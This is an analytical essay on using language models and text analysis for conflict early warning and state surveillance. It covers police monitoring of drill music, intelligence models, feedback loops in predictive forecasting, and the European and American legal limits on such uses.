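Text analysis has so far played a small part in conflict early warning. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Brussels where researchers presented ways of finding coups and human rights violations in news text. A survey of policymakers found that most regularly used numerical data but few used AI tools, partly because they lacked access, training and trust in the data.

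### Police and drill music in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police has watched drill music videos since September 2015. Drill is a form of rap, often about rival groups and street violence, and is particularly popular among young Black people in Britain. The force had collected 1,400 of the videos by the time YouTube began large-scale removals, according to Police Professional's *YouTube deletes violent 'drill music' videos targeted by the MPS*. Detective Superintendent Mike West told the magazine that officers only sought the removal of videos they believed raised the risk of violence.

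Most drill songs are about gangs rather than politics, so the violence usually falls outside conflict forecasters' definition of political violence. Monitoring drill is still the closest existing example of a state reading an art form for warnings and acting on individual works.

In June 2019 British police set up Project Alpha, which searches social media for gang material. The government has given it £4.8 million, according to VICE, and its database has 34 categories and has taken in 1,006 rap videos since 2020. A decision notice from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes "proactive and covert methods". The Justice Gap's *New details revealed about Met scheme to ‘scour’ children’s social media* calls it large-scale profiling that collects children's personal data, and reports that the police didn't consult experts on youth violence. Officers interpret the lyrics themselves,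 and none of these accounts describes software that interprets them.

The number of police requests to platforms has been hard to establish. *UK Drill Music* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gave the police's figure of 286 requests between June 2021 and May 2022. The police then found errors in their answer, and the Board published corrected figures of 992 requests and 879 removals. All 992 requests concerned drill, and the police told the Board they had made none about any other genre.

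Later figures, for YouTube alone, are lower. The police, answering a freedom of information request, reported 367 referrals in the year to March 2023, 292 in the following year and 68 in the nine months after that. YouTube removed 89 per cent of these 727 videos.

That percentage measures how often a company agreed with the police, not how often the police were right. The police told the Oversight Board that their officers help platforms understand the context and language they need to make a decision. A platform that relies on officers for the meaning of a lyric can hardly check their interpretation. The Board also found that Meta didn't require police requests to meet any minimum criteria.

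The police appear never to have published how often violence followed the videos they flagged. They could start by checking the 113 requests from 2021–2022 that platforms refused. If attacks rarely followed the videos that stayed online, officers probably overestimated the danger, although platforms may have refused mainly the weakest requests.

In one case an independent body did check the police's reading of a song. In January 2022 the rapper Chinx (OS) posted a clip of his track "Secrets Not Safe" on Instagram. Index on Censorship reports that Meta removed the clip, and that he lost his account, after the police argued that it could lead to retaliation between gangs. The Oversight Board overturned the removal. DJ Mag's *Police are taking down more UK drill and rap videos than ever* describes how removals can set back a career. Abra Cadabra took another two years to reach the Top 30 after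 the police referred his song "On Deck" to YouTube. An officer also tried to get streaming services and radio stations to drop songs.

The Metropolitan Police denies treating drill as inherently criminal and says it trains its staff accordingly. Open Rights Group's *Project Alpha* notes that the force checked the scheme for racial bias and found none. The figures alone can't settle the matter, since threats between London gangs may appear mostly in drill. But a unit that looks for threats in one genre will find them there, so its records can't show whether other genres contain fewer.

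### A model trained on Palestinians' phone calls

In March 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had trained a large language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. The model was meant to answer questions about the people under surveillance and to process spoken dialects, which commercial models handled badly.

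The best evidence that the project existed is a 2024 conference talk in which Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist, said his team had tried to gather all the Arabic text the state had ever held. Claims about the model's uses come from unnamed sources, one of whom said that such tools help track human rights activists and Palestinian construction as well as prevent shootings. Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether the army had deployed the model. Nobody has published a test of its accuracy.

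### Monitoring tools for clients in China

In a February 2025 threat report, OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose users had asked for help with code and sales pitches for a tool that collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. The tool looked for calls to join protests about human rights in China. The users claimed that their reports went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in Western countries.

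In October 2025 OpenAI described another user who wanted a plan for a social media "probe" that would search for political, ethnic or religious content, supposedly for a government client. Someone using a different account asked for help with a proposal for a warning model that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with police records.

The requests are well documented because OpenAI could see them. But OpenAI could not confirm the clients, and it found no sign that its own models were running these tools. People who write sales pitches also have reason to exaggerate. The reports show that someone in China wanted to sell such systems to the state, but not whether the systems worked.

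### Visas, watchlists and beliefs in the United States

In March 2025 Axios reported, citing senior State Department officials, that the department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. It wanted to revoke the visas of people who appeared to support Hamas or other groups on its terrorism list. The department has published neither the criteria nor an error rate.

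Other evidence suggests that people did much of the selecting. At a trial in July 2025, a Department of Homeland Security official testified that his analysts had reviewed about 5,000 names of student protesters. Most came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists people it considers hostile to Israel. Such a list also produces false alarms, and nobody has measured how many there are either.

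In August 2025 the State Department told the Associated Press that it was checking all 55 million holders of American visas for grounds to revoke them. If a tool wrongly flagged 1 per cent of these people, 550,000 would come under suspicion.

Homeland Security's inventory shows that its agencies use AI to read social media posts. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026) counted more than 200 uses of AI in the inventory, almost 40 per cent more than six months earlier. ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, had added 24, including tools for reviewing tips, social media and data from phones. In *Mission Creep*, published by an organisation that campaigns for immigrants, Hubbard (2026) argues that agencies first justified such monitoring at the border and now use it on people across the country. The inventory supports his account of the growth in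 tools, but doesn't show how many citizens they cover.

A presidential memorandum of September 2025, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*, told federal investigators to break up networks before they commit violence. It lists beliefs that it describes as common among violent groups, including opposition to capitalism, Christianity and America; extreme views on migration, race and gender; hostility towards people with traditional views of the family or religion; and support for overthrowing the government, which is closer to violence than the others. The memorandum doesn't order automatic reading of posts, and offers no evidence of how often people with these beliefs turn violent.

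The FBI has separately asked companies about predictive AI for its terrorism watchlist, though at that stage it was only gathering information. Coin Center's *The FBI wants to use predictive AI for its watchlist* notes that the analysis would cover only records the bureau already holds, but warns that these could include lawful political views. The danger would come from combining such AI with the memorandum, because a model trained on files opened under the memorandum's list would treat the listed beliefs as signs of risk.

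### Russia's search for "social tension"

Russian officials use almost the same vocabulary as conflict forecasters. The company Medialogia advertised Prisma, a product that monitored social media for growing social tension and protest moods, and Russian journalists have reported that the Kremlin used it. Roskomnadzor, the state's media and internet regulator, planned a system called Vepr ("wild boar") to find points of tension online and predict how they would spread.

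In 2022 the *New York Times* examined nearly 160,000 leaked documents from the regulator's office in the region of Bashkortostan. It reported that staff had tracked critics online, helped to identify the people behind anonymous accounts and passed details to the security services. The files document this monitoring well, but they don't show how well the forecasting software worked, and neither Medialogia nor the regulator appears to have published a test. A government that prosecutes protesters can use a forecast of protest whether or not anyone would have been violent.

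### What changes when reading is cheap

Secret police have long read people's letters, but an officer had to read each one. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, a small language model could read a billion messages of 150 tokens each for $15,000. Officers who spent ten seconds on each message would need 2.8 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,600 people. If the model flagged 1 per cent of the messages, officers would still have ten million to check, and a busy agency would be tempted to act on the flags alone.

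Language models also make it practical for agencies to analyse intercepted private messages in bulk. People write more frankly to friends than in public, so these messages probably contain more real plans. They also contain more sarcasm, boasting and anger that nobody intends to act on, and their meaning often depends on earlier conversations.

Minority languages used to give their speakers some protection because agencies had few people who could read them. Models can now read many of these languages, although often badly. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker who had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". The police released him a few hours later, and Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

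Models can also infer personal details that people haven't stated. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at the Swiss university ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 users of the discussion site Reddit and asked about details such as where the users lived, their income and their sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of employing people to do the same work. Political and religious beliefs leave similar traces in what people write. Police could therefore record a political label for someone who has never posted about politics, and that person would have no particular sentence to explain or dispute.

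### Why writers and minorities are exposed

Project Cassandra gives a book points if the state has banned it or put pressure on its author. That may help a foreign ministry monitoring another country, but if a censoring government used the same score, banning a novel would raise the novel's score, which the government could then cite as a reason to watch the novelist.

A novel by Boualem Sansal received the highest score in Cassandra's database. Algeria arrested him in November 2024, sentenced him to five years in prison over remarks about the country's borders, and pardoned him about a year after his arrest. Nothing suggests that the Algerian government knew of the score or needed it to target him. But a list of a country's most "dangerous" novels is also a list of authors whom its government may want to silence, so a foreign ministry that holds one should consider who else might see it.

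Grievance is an equally poor sign that an individual is dangerous. Suppose 60 per cent of future attackers complain online about their treatment by the state, and so do 20 per cent of everyone else. Among the 10 million accounts, a model that flagged such complaints would flag two million people to find 60 attackers. Each flagged person would have a risk of about 3 in 100,000, which is three times the average but still tiny. Members of a minority that the state treats badly will complain more often, so the model will flag them more often even if none of them is planning anything. If flags lead to police visits, people may stop complaining in public, or the visits may create new hostility.

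### The security services' case

Security services reply that some attackers do give warning and that ignoring them gets people killed. The British regulator's notice records that Project Alpha found threats that other police methods would have missed. Dazed's *YouTube deletes UK drill music videos* describes Junior Simpson, a 17-year-old rapper who had written about knife attacks in a song. He and three accomplices later stabbed and killed 15-year-old Jermaine Goupall. The magazine adds that nobody has shown that such music causes violence. Even to treat the songs as a warning sign, police need to know how many teenagers wrote similar ones and stabbed nobody.

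The largest reported numbers come from Israel. Haaretz reported in April 2017 that the security services had arrested about 400 Palestinians suspected of planning attacks, after monitoring social networks during a wave of stabbings and car-rammings. Officials attributed part of the fall in attacks to this monitoring. Some of those arrested were probably about to attack, but the arrests make it impossible to know which ones.

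In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 terrorists who had acted alone or nearly alone. In 64 per cent of cases, the person had told family or friends of their intention, so warnings often exist before an attack. Because the study covers only people who became terrorists, it can't show how many others make similar remarks and do nothing.

The case is strongest for explicit threats that name a target or a date. Suppose software looked only for those, caught 30 of the 100 future attackers and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the other account holders. That would be about 100 wrong flags, so nearly a quarter of all its flags would be right, compared with one in 1,100 for the broader system. It would miss the other 70 attackers. Some of them will have told a brother or a friend, who is more likely to call the police if the police haven't been reading the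 family's messages.

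## How a warning changes what it predicts

A government that receives a warning of political violence can ignore it. If it acts, it may prevent the violence, provoke violence that would not otherwise have happened, or teach people to hide the signs it was watching. The table shows how each outcome looks to someone who later checks the warning against events.

| Response | What follows | How the warning scores |
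|---|---|---|
| The government ignores it | The violence happens | Correct |
| The government acts and prevents the violence | Nothing happens | False alarm |
| The government acts and provokes people | Violence breaks out | Correct |
| The government acts and people hide their plans | The signs disappear, and any later violence comes as a surprise | False alarm now, perhaps a missed event later |

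A forecast of violence counts as correct if people ignore the warning and violence follows, or if the warning itself provokes the violence, so an accuracy score alone can't show whether a warning system did any good.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Computer scientists call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

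Machine learning normally assumes that a model's cases come from a fixed distribution, meaning that each combination of circumstances and outcomes has a set frequency. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. If θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution that results when people act on that model's predictions. The model's performative risk is its average error on the cases it has helped to create:

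PR(θ) = average of error(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ)

Since θ appears twice, a change to the model alters both the forecasts and the events that test them. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases that θ* produces:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of error(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model on new data gives the same model again.

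One of their examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to political violence. Suppose that without any forecast the chance of violence is 60 per cent in the north of a country and 40 per cent in the south. Suppose also that for every 10 points a forecast lies above or below 50 per cent, the real chance moves another 3 points the same way. Forecasters publish 60 and 40 per cent, and the real chances become 63 and 37. They retrain and publish 63 and 37, and the real chances become 63.9 and 36.1. The process settles at a stable point of 64.3 and 35.7 per cent, where the forecasts match the real chances. An auditor would find the forecasts perfectly calibrated, although they had caused 4.3 points of the north's risk.

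An exaggerated forecast can be more accurate than the stable one. If the forecasters published 75 per cent for the north and 25 per cent for the south, the real chances would be 67.5 and 32.5 per cent, and the Brier score would improve from 0.230 at the stable point to 0.225. Exaggerating makes the north more violent and the south calmer, so both become easier to predict. In their review *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning a pattern from steering people towards one. Rewarding forecasters only for accuracy also rewards them for steering.

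Social scientists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can account for its own effect and still be right. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a computer can find such forecasts efficiently, but that they can be worthless. Suppose the forecast itself determines the chance of violence, so that a region given a forecast of 10 per cent has a 10 per cent chance. A forecaster who gives every region 50 per cent is then perfectly calibrated, even though the forecasts don't distinguish between regions and cause five times as much violence as forecasts of 10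 per cent would have.

### More patrols, more arrests

A warning can also change the records while the violence stays the same. Suppose an interior ministry has 1,000 patrols a month for two districts. A patrol has a 10 per cent chance of making an arrest for a riot-related offence in district A and an 11 per cent chance in district B. Each month a model divides the patrols between the districts in proportion to the previous month's arrests.

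| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Arrests in A | Arrests in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 12 | 260 | 740 | 26 | 81 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |

After two years, B has eleven times as many recorded arrests as A, although it is only slightly more dangerous. If the two districts were equally dangerous but B had started with 60 per cent of the patrols, it would keep about 60 per cent, and the model would never correct the mistake.

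Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a similar result for a model that keeps all its old records. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, it eventually sends every patrol to the second district, but this can be very slow. If the ministry started with 100 past arrests on file for each district and never discarded any records, it would take more than two centuries for B's share of the patrols to reach two thirds. The danger is much greater in systems that give most weight to recent records, as some commercial ones do.

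Dividing arrests by patrols would solve the problem in this example, since it gives 10 per cent for A and 11 per cent for B in every month. Ensign and colleagues found that correcting the records before the model uses them prevents the runaway effect. Including crimes that residents report reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

Older methods have the same weakness. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot spots policing, in which officers go where past crime was highest. The software was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions the bias sent more police to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier simulations of other cities had shown. The paper also describes a field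 trial that found no sign of racial bias in arrests when software chose the patrol areas instead of human analysts. That trial didn't examine what happens when the software learns for years from arrests made in the areas it chose.

Conflict forecasts trained on deaths are less easily distorted by their own warnings, because a killing is harder to miss than a minor offence. The risk of distortion would be much greater if a ministry measured unrest by arrests, seized leaflets or police reports of "extremist" meetings.

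### When repression provokes violence

A warning could bring about the violence it predicts by prompting repression, frightening off investors and donors, leading rivals to arm, or making people believe that civil war is coming. Researchers have measured the effects of repression, but the claims about the other three rest mostly on argument.

During the second Palestinian uprising, the Israeli army demolished some houses as punishment, because a suicide attacker or someone suspected of involvement in attacks had lived there. It demolished others as a precaution, because of their location, regardless of what their owners had done. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, compared changes over time in each district. A one-standard-deviation increase in punitive demolitions reduced the number of suicide attackers from an average district by 11.7 per cent, while a one-standard-deviation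 increase in precautionary demolitions raised it by 48.7 per cent.

The comparison matters for early warning because a regional risk score also gives a government information about a place, not about what anyone there has done. The army may have demolished houses where it already expected trouble, which would explain part of the increase. Benmelech and colleagues tested for this and still found the effect, but their data on precautionary demolitions covered only two years and came mostly from Gaza.

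The evidence from Northern Ireland is more mixed. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte studied six British attempts to stop attacks by Irish Republicans. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the risk of attacks rose after three of them, including internment, in which the authorities detained nearly 2,000 suspects. It fell after one, a surge of more than 30,000 troops called Operation Motorman, and didn't change after the other two. Of the six, internment is the closest to acting on a forecast, because it punishes people for what they might do.

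Studies of protest also give mixed results. Castro (2024), in *The Backlash Effect of State Coercion*, found that arrests and beatings were correlated with more protest in Chile in 2019, but police may make more arrests when they expect bigger crowds. *Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty* uses a stronger design, repeated interviews with the same Zimbabweans. Opposition supporters and people with no party became more willing to protest after repression in their area, even though they thought protesting had become riskier. But in Russia, Tertytchnaya found that denying permits made it harder for protesters to win public support. A refused permit creates less outrage than a beating and makes the protesters look like lawbreakers.

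None of these studies examines a government that acted on a forecast based on texts. They show how much damage a bad response can do, but not how often a warning leads to one.

### Money and weapons

A warning of political violence could make unrest more likely by raising a government's borrowing costs. If lenders respond by raising the interest rate from 5 to 9 per cent, a government that has to refinance $10 billion of debt pays another $400 million a year, leaving less for salaries, schools and police. To test this, researchers would have to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the bad news behind it, which investors also read. Donors might also withdraw staff and projects from a country that forecasters rate as dangerous, but researchers would need evidence that they left because of the rating rather than the danger itself.

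The argument about weapons depends on the advantage of striking first. Suppose each of two militias expects to lose 1,000 fighters if the other attacks first, 600 if it attacks first itself, and none if both wait. A militia does better to wait if it puts the chance of being attacked below 60 per cent. If a public forecast raises both sides' estimates from 40 to 65 per cent, both will attack. The forecast will then look too low, although neither side would have attacked without it. A confidential warning to a mediator wouldn't have this effect.

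Rivals don't always react this way. In Winter's comparison of two crises, newspapers exaggerated the other side's threats in 1914 but not in 1962.

### O'Toole, Walter and the American rating

The Irish journalist Fintan O'Toole thinks talk of civil war helped make Northern Ireland more violent. In January 1972, when he was 13, British paratroopers opened fire after a civil rights march in Derry, killing 13 people and fatally wounding another. His father came home in Dublin and told the family to prepare for civil war. In *Beware Prophecies of Civil War*, History News Network's extract from his *Atlantic* essay, O'Toole argues that reasonable people on both sides also expected civil war. Each side thought the other would attack and wanted to act first. He calls such premonitions "a warrant for carnage" and thinks they were the reason 1972 was one of the conflict's most murderous years.

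O'Toole is a good witness to the mood, but violence that year had other causes. The shootings in Derry enraged people regardless of what they expected to happen next, and internment, which raised the risk of attacks, had begun only the previous August. His father's forecast was also partly right. Thousands of people died over 30 years, and although O'Toole says the conflict never became a civil war, it was an armed conflict by UCDP's definition.

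The American political scientist Barbara Walter, whose book *How Civil Wars Start* came out in January 2022, chose to warn the public. In *'They are preparing for war'*, a Washington Post interview from that period, she argued that researchers know a great deal about how civil wars begin and that the United States was coming dangerously close to those conditions. According to the National Press Foundation, she also told journalists what to watch for, explaining that the Political Instability Task Force, a group of experts, had examined 38 risk factors and found that a failing democracy and factionalism mattered most. Factionalism means that parties divide along racial, religious or ethnic lines.

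In a democracy, the case for publishing such warnings is strong. Voters can't repair institutions if nobody tells them they are failing, and if extremists are already preparing for war, silence leaves only everyone else uninformed. Critics reply that a best-seller reaches the extremists too. Duck of Minerva's *Predictions of a “second civil war” and the narrative landscape* (2023) calls the book well-intended but says it fed a national obsession, and that what academics say can affect recruitment into extremist groups. Neither side has measured the effect. A survey experiment could begin to do so by showing a civil war forecast to a random half of the participants, then asking everyone whether they would support violence or buy a gun.

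The dispute over the American rating shows how a forecast changes as people repeat it. The CIA funds the task force behind the model. In September 2026, Armitage (2026) wrote in *Scored on the CIA's Instability Model* that the model put the United States in its highest-risk category for civil war, coup or collapse, and used this to support the case for states leaving the union. A day later, Crosscheck's *Did the CIA's Instability Model Put the US in the Highest-Risk Category* (2026) rated the claim "Mixed". The United States did meet the model's criteria for the highest risk in 2020, but academics applied them, not the CIA. According to Fox News, Walter had already told a PBS interviewer that the CIA isn't allowed to look at the United States and that she was extrapolating from the two main risk factors.

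The rating comes from a published rule that anyone can apply, though the CIA's name makes it sound like a secret finding about America. "Highest-risk category" is also hard to interpret without a probability, which can be below 10 per cent a year for an event as rare as a new war. No civil war has broken out in the United States since 2020, though the Capitol riot took place in January 2021. That is consistent with a moderate risk, a mistaken rating or a warning that people heeded, and one country's history isn't enough to tell which is right.

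Armitage's essay is the best example of a rating adding to the danger it describes. It uses the rating to argue for secession, and an attempt to break up the country would itself raise the risk of civil war. But Armitage also gives other reasons for secession, and there is no evidence that the rating persuaded anyone who wasn't already convinced.

### When the signs disappear

In March 2011 Zimbabwe's authorities learned that the opposition was planning a march against the government. They mobilised riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to introduce a model in which a government looks for signs of protest and an opposition decides whether to plan openly, in secret or not at all. Planning in secret is harder, but the government is less able to stop it. The government blocks a protest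 whenever it considers one likely enough. Where a government does this consistently, the protests that still happen are hard to predict, because it has already stopped the predictable ones.

One study measured prevention using alerts that a security company issued to its clients from 2010 to 2019. It treated a month in which no alert announced a protest in advance as a sign of prevention. The measure matched known periods of martial law and emergency rule well. It also rose when higher export prices gave governments more money, while the open use of force against protesters did not. Foreign governments imposed sanctions after open violence but not after prevention, which gives rulers another reason to act early and quietly.

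The same thing could spoil a warning system built on social media. EMBERS caught most of its protests because organisers announced them. If police had used its alerts to arrest the organisers, the announcements would probably have stopped, and the system would have lost its best source while people were still angry.

Novelists and publishers can hide things too. Siegel (2020), in slides on Saudi Twitter, distinguishes direct deterrence, in which repression silences the critics the state punishes, from indirect deterrence, in which it silences others who see the punishment. Repression may also provoke more criticism, and earlier studies differ on which effect is stronger. No published study appears to have followed writers or publishers who knew that a state was scoring their books, so how scoring would affect literature is a matter of argument.

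Suppose 20 of a country's 200 new novels each year portray a neighbouring people as villains. If half of these authors learn about the scoring and tone down their villains, the country's score will halve although hostility hasn't changed. Language models make it easy for a writer to do this, by asking a public model which passages of a manuscript look dangerous and revising them until the score drops. *Performative Prediction* (2020) treats such behaviour, which computer scientists call strategic classification, as a special case of its theory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an input as little as possible to get a different result. Developers can retrain the model on the new euphemisms, but writers can then change their wording again.

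Writers and governments would also have reason to manipulate the scores. Since a ban raises a book's score under Project Cassandra's system, a novelist who wanted foreign attention could provoke a ban. A government that wanted to look stable could stop banning books publicly and pressure publishers by telephone instead, which would lower its country's scores while making censorship worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people start treating it as a target.

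Analysts could look for self-censorship by comparing published novels with works by exiles or with manuscripts that publishers rejected. If hostility falls only in the published books, self-censorship is a more likely explanation than peace. Keeping the scoring secret would also keep it from influencing what writers publish for a while, but nobody outside the ministry could then check the scores.

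### Warnings that nobody acts on

Many warnings don't lead to any action that could change what they predict. Bressan (2024) gives three examples in *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace*, her EUISS brief on the EU's warning system. Despite outside warnings, the EU increased its spending on crisis prevention in Georgia only after the 2008 war began. It also made no serious effort at prevention in Mali before the 2012 crisis or in Burkina Faso before 2015. Most of the money that the EU and its member states label as prevention goes to managing existing crises.

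Bressan attributes this only partly to a lack of political will. Officials also can't be expected to respond to vague warnings from unclear sources, and an effective warning has to take their constraints into account. Her main remedy comes from humanitarian agencies, which agree in advance what they will do and set aside money that a flood or storm forecast automatically releases. A conflict version might commit a ministry to sending a mediator within two weeks whenever a country's risk passes 10 per cent. But a government or rebel group that knows the threshold can try to cross it or stay below it.

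The same gap was a main theme of the Data for Peace conference in June 2026, which drew 150 people to Stockholm and more than 1,500 registrations for an online day. The organisers' report, *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), examines whether the field is closing the gap, and whom early warning systems serve and belong to. In the United States, the Council on Foreign Relations' *American Crisis Management for a New Era* argues that the government has no rigorous routine for foreign crises, and offers planners a checklist and ready-made playbooks. These would help officials respond faster, but not judge whether a response works.

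Evidence on whether prevention pays is thin. When prevention succeeds, Bressan notes, people doubt that a crisis was ever coming. Mueller and Rauh's estimate that intervention pays at a 4 per cent risk of war assumes that one intervention in four succeeds, and that none of them ever starts a war. Their formula can be extended to include that possibility. If r is the risk of war, p the chance that an intervention prevents it, q the chance that an intervention provokes a war in a country that would have stayed calm, D the damage of a war and I the price of the intervention, acting is worthwhile when

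r × p × D − (1 − r) × q × D > I

With these figures, a q of 1 per cent raises the break-even risk from 4 to 7.7 per cent. A q of 5 per cent raises it to 20 per cent, which would rule out intervening in almost any country that has been peaceful for a decade. Nobody has good estimates of p or q for the things a foreign ministry does, but a mediator's visit is much less likely to start a war than mass arrests are. A ministry can therefore justify sending a mediator on a much weaker warning than it would need to help another government detain suspects.

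## Legal and contractual limits on state use

European law and AI companies' terms restrict forecasts about a country much less than forecasts about a person. A foreign ministry that has a language model score another country's novels for hostility, and receives one figure a year, faces few rules as long as it keeps no names. A police force that has the same model score its own citizens' posts, and receives a list of names, is subject to bans, court judgments and special protection for political opinions, though each of these has gaps.

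### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for others it calls high-risk. It exempts systems that governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The Act would therefore not cover a defence ministry that scored foreign novels for signs of political violence to plan its deployments.

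The EU AI Act probably covers a foreign ministry that uses such a system to help decide where to send a mediator, but it imposes almost no requirements on the system. According to Recital 42, one of the Act's explanatory notes, the ban on predicting crime doesn't apply to risk analysis that isn't based on profiling individuals. The recital's examples are fraud by companies and smuggling routes, and a yearly score for a country's novels is even further from profiling a person.

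The word "exclusively" matters when software moves between ministries. If an interior ministry borrowed the novel-scoring system and ran it on domestic posts to help the police, the Act would cover that use. The ministry might reply that it was protecting national security. Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, note that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act covers. They also think a future ruling could narrow the exclusion to fit earlier European case law.

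For police, the central rule is Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, it bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator. The European Commission's guidelines exempt software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*.

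It is illegal for police to use a model to rate a man a high risk for rioting on the grounds that he is young, lives in a certain district and complains about the government. If he has posted that he will burn down the town hall on Friday, however, officers may use software to help assess him, because the post is a fact linked to a crime.

The difficult cases lie between these two. If the force adds one old arrest to the man's profile, it can argue that the prediction no longer rests "solely" on profiling. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that three conditions must all hold before the ban applies, which sets a high threshold. A force could also call its output a "hostility score" and claim that it doesn't predict crime. A court would probably look at how officers used the score, but the wording of the ban leaves room for that argument.

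A system that avoids the ban this way is usually classed as high-risk. The high-risk list includes police tools that assess someone's risk of offending partly on other evidence, and tools that assess risks in migration, asylum and border control. The companies that make these tools will have to test their accuracy, keep records and design them so that people can oversee them.

Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. National Law Review confirms that the delay covers law enforcement. A system already in use by then comes under the rules only if its makers change its design significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that installs a risk tool in 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before the high-risk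 rules apply.

### Political opinions and protest in European law

Data protection law still applies to the police in the meantime, because the European Union left it unchanged. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives political opinions and religious beliefs extra protection. A separate directive allows police to process such data only where strictly necessary, even when people have published their opinions themselves. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data count as sensitive if someone can infer a sensitive fact from them. A political label that a model infers from posts about football or rent would therefore probably count as sensitive.

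These rules can also apply to the ministry. If it keeps a living novelist's name beside a danger score, it holds personal data, and probably data about her politics. The GDPR protects people whatever their nationality or place of residence, so an Algerian novelist could in principle complain about a ministry in Berlin. The ministry might answer that the GDPR doesn't cover national security or the EU's common foreign and security policy. But Germany's own data protection act extends the same rules to public bodies' work outside the GDPR's scope, unless another law provides otherwise.

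The European Court of Human Rights binds more countries than the AI Act does, including Britain. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), it considered police records on John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties with no convictions. A database on "domestic extremism" listed the protests he attended because some other protesters had been violent. The court ruled that keeping these records violated his right to private life, and stressed that data about political opinions need stronger protection. A file that scored Catt's posts would be hard to defend after this ruling.

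In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police monitoring Telegram found pictures of Nikolay Glukhin on the Moscow underground with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. They used facial recognition to identify him and then to find and arrest him. The European Court of Human Rights found violations of his rights to privacy and free expression. Because his protest was peaceful, the judges saw no pressing need for such intrusive technology. They didn't forbid police to search public posts, and they might well accept such searches in a case of threatened violence.

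The court has been more permissive about intelligence agencies. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but found Britain's system unlawful for three reasons. A minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants. The warrant applications didn't describe the types of search terms analysts would use, and search terms linked to a particular person didn't need advance approval.

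Language models make these safeguards harder to apply. An agency that instructs a model to find "hostile" messages has no list of search terms for a judge to examine. The nearest equivalent is the instruction and tests of which messages it picks out, but the judgment doesn't cover these.

Foreigners can sometimes use these rights too. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the court let two people living outside Britain complain about interception in Britain. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the constitution protects foreigners abroad from German surveillance of their communications. Both rulings concern intercepted messages, so they would matter to a ministry that analysed private chats alongside novels, but not to one that analysed only books it had bought.

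### Police files and free speech in the United States

American police can generally read public posts without a warrant, and the First Amendment mainly limits how they can respond. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government cannot punish someone for advocating violence unless the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The First Amendment also does not protect true threats. Arresting someone only because a model gave their writing a high hostility score would therefore be unconstitutional.

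The monitoring itself is harder to challenge. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court voted five to four to reject a suit over the Army's surveillance of civilian political activity. The plaintiffs said the programme discouraged people from speaking, but the majority held that this alone didn't give them the right to sue.

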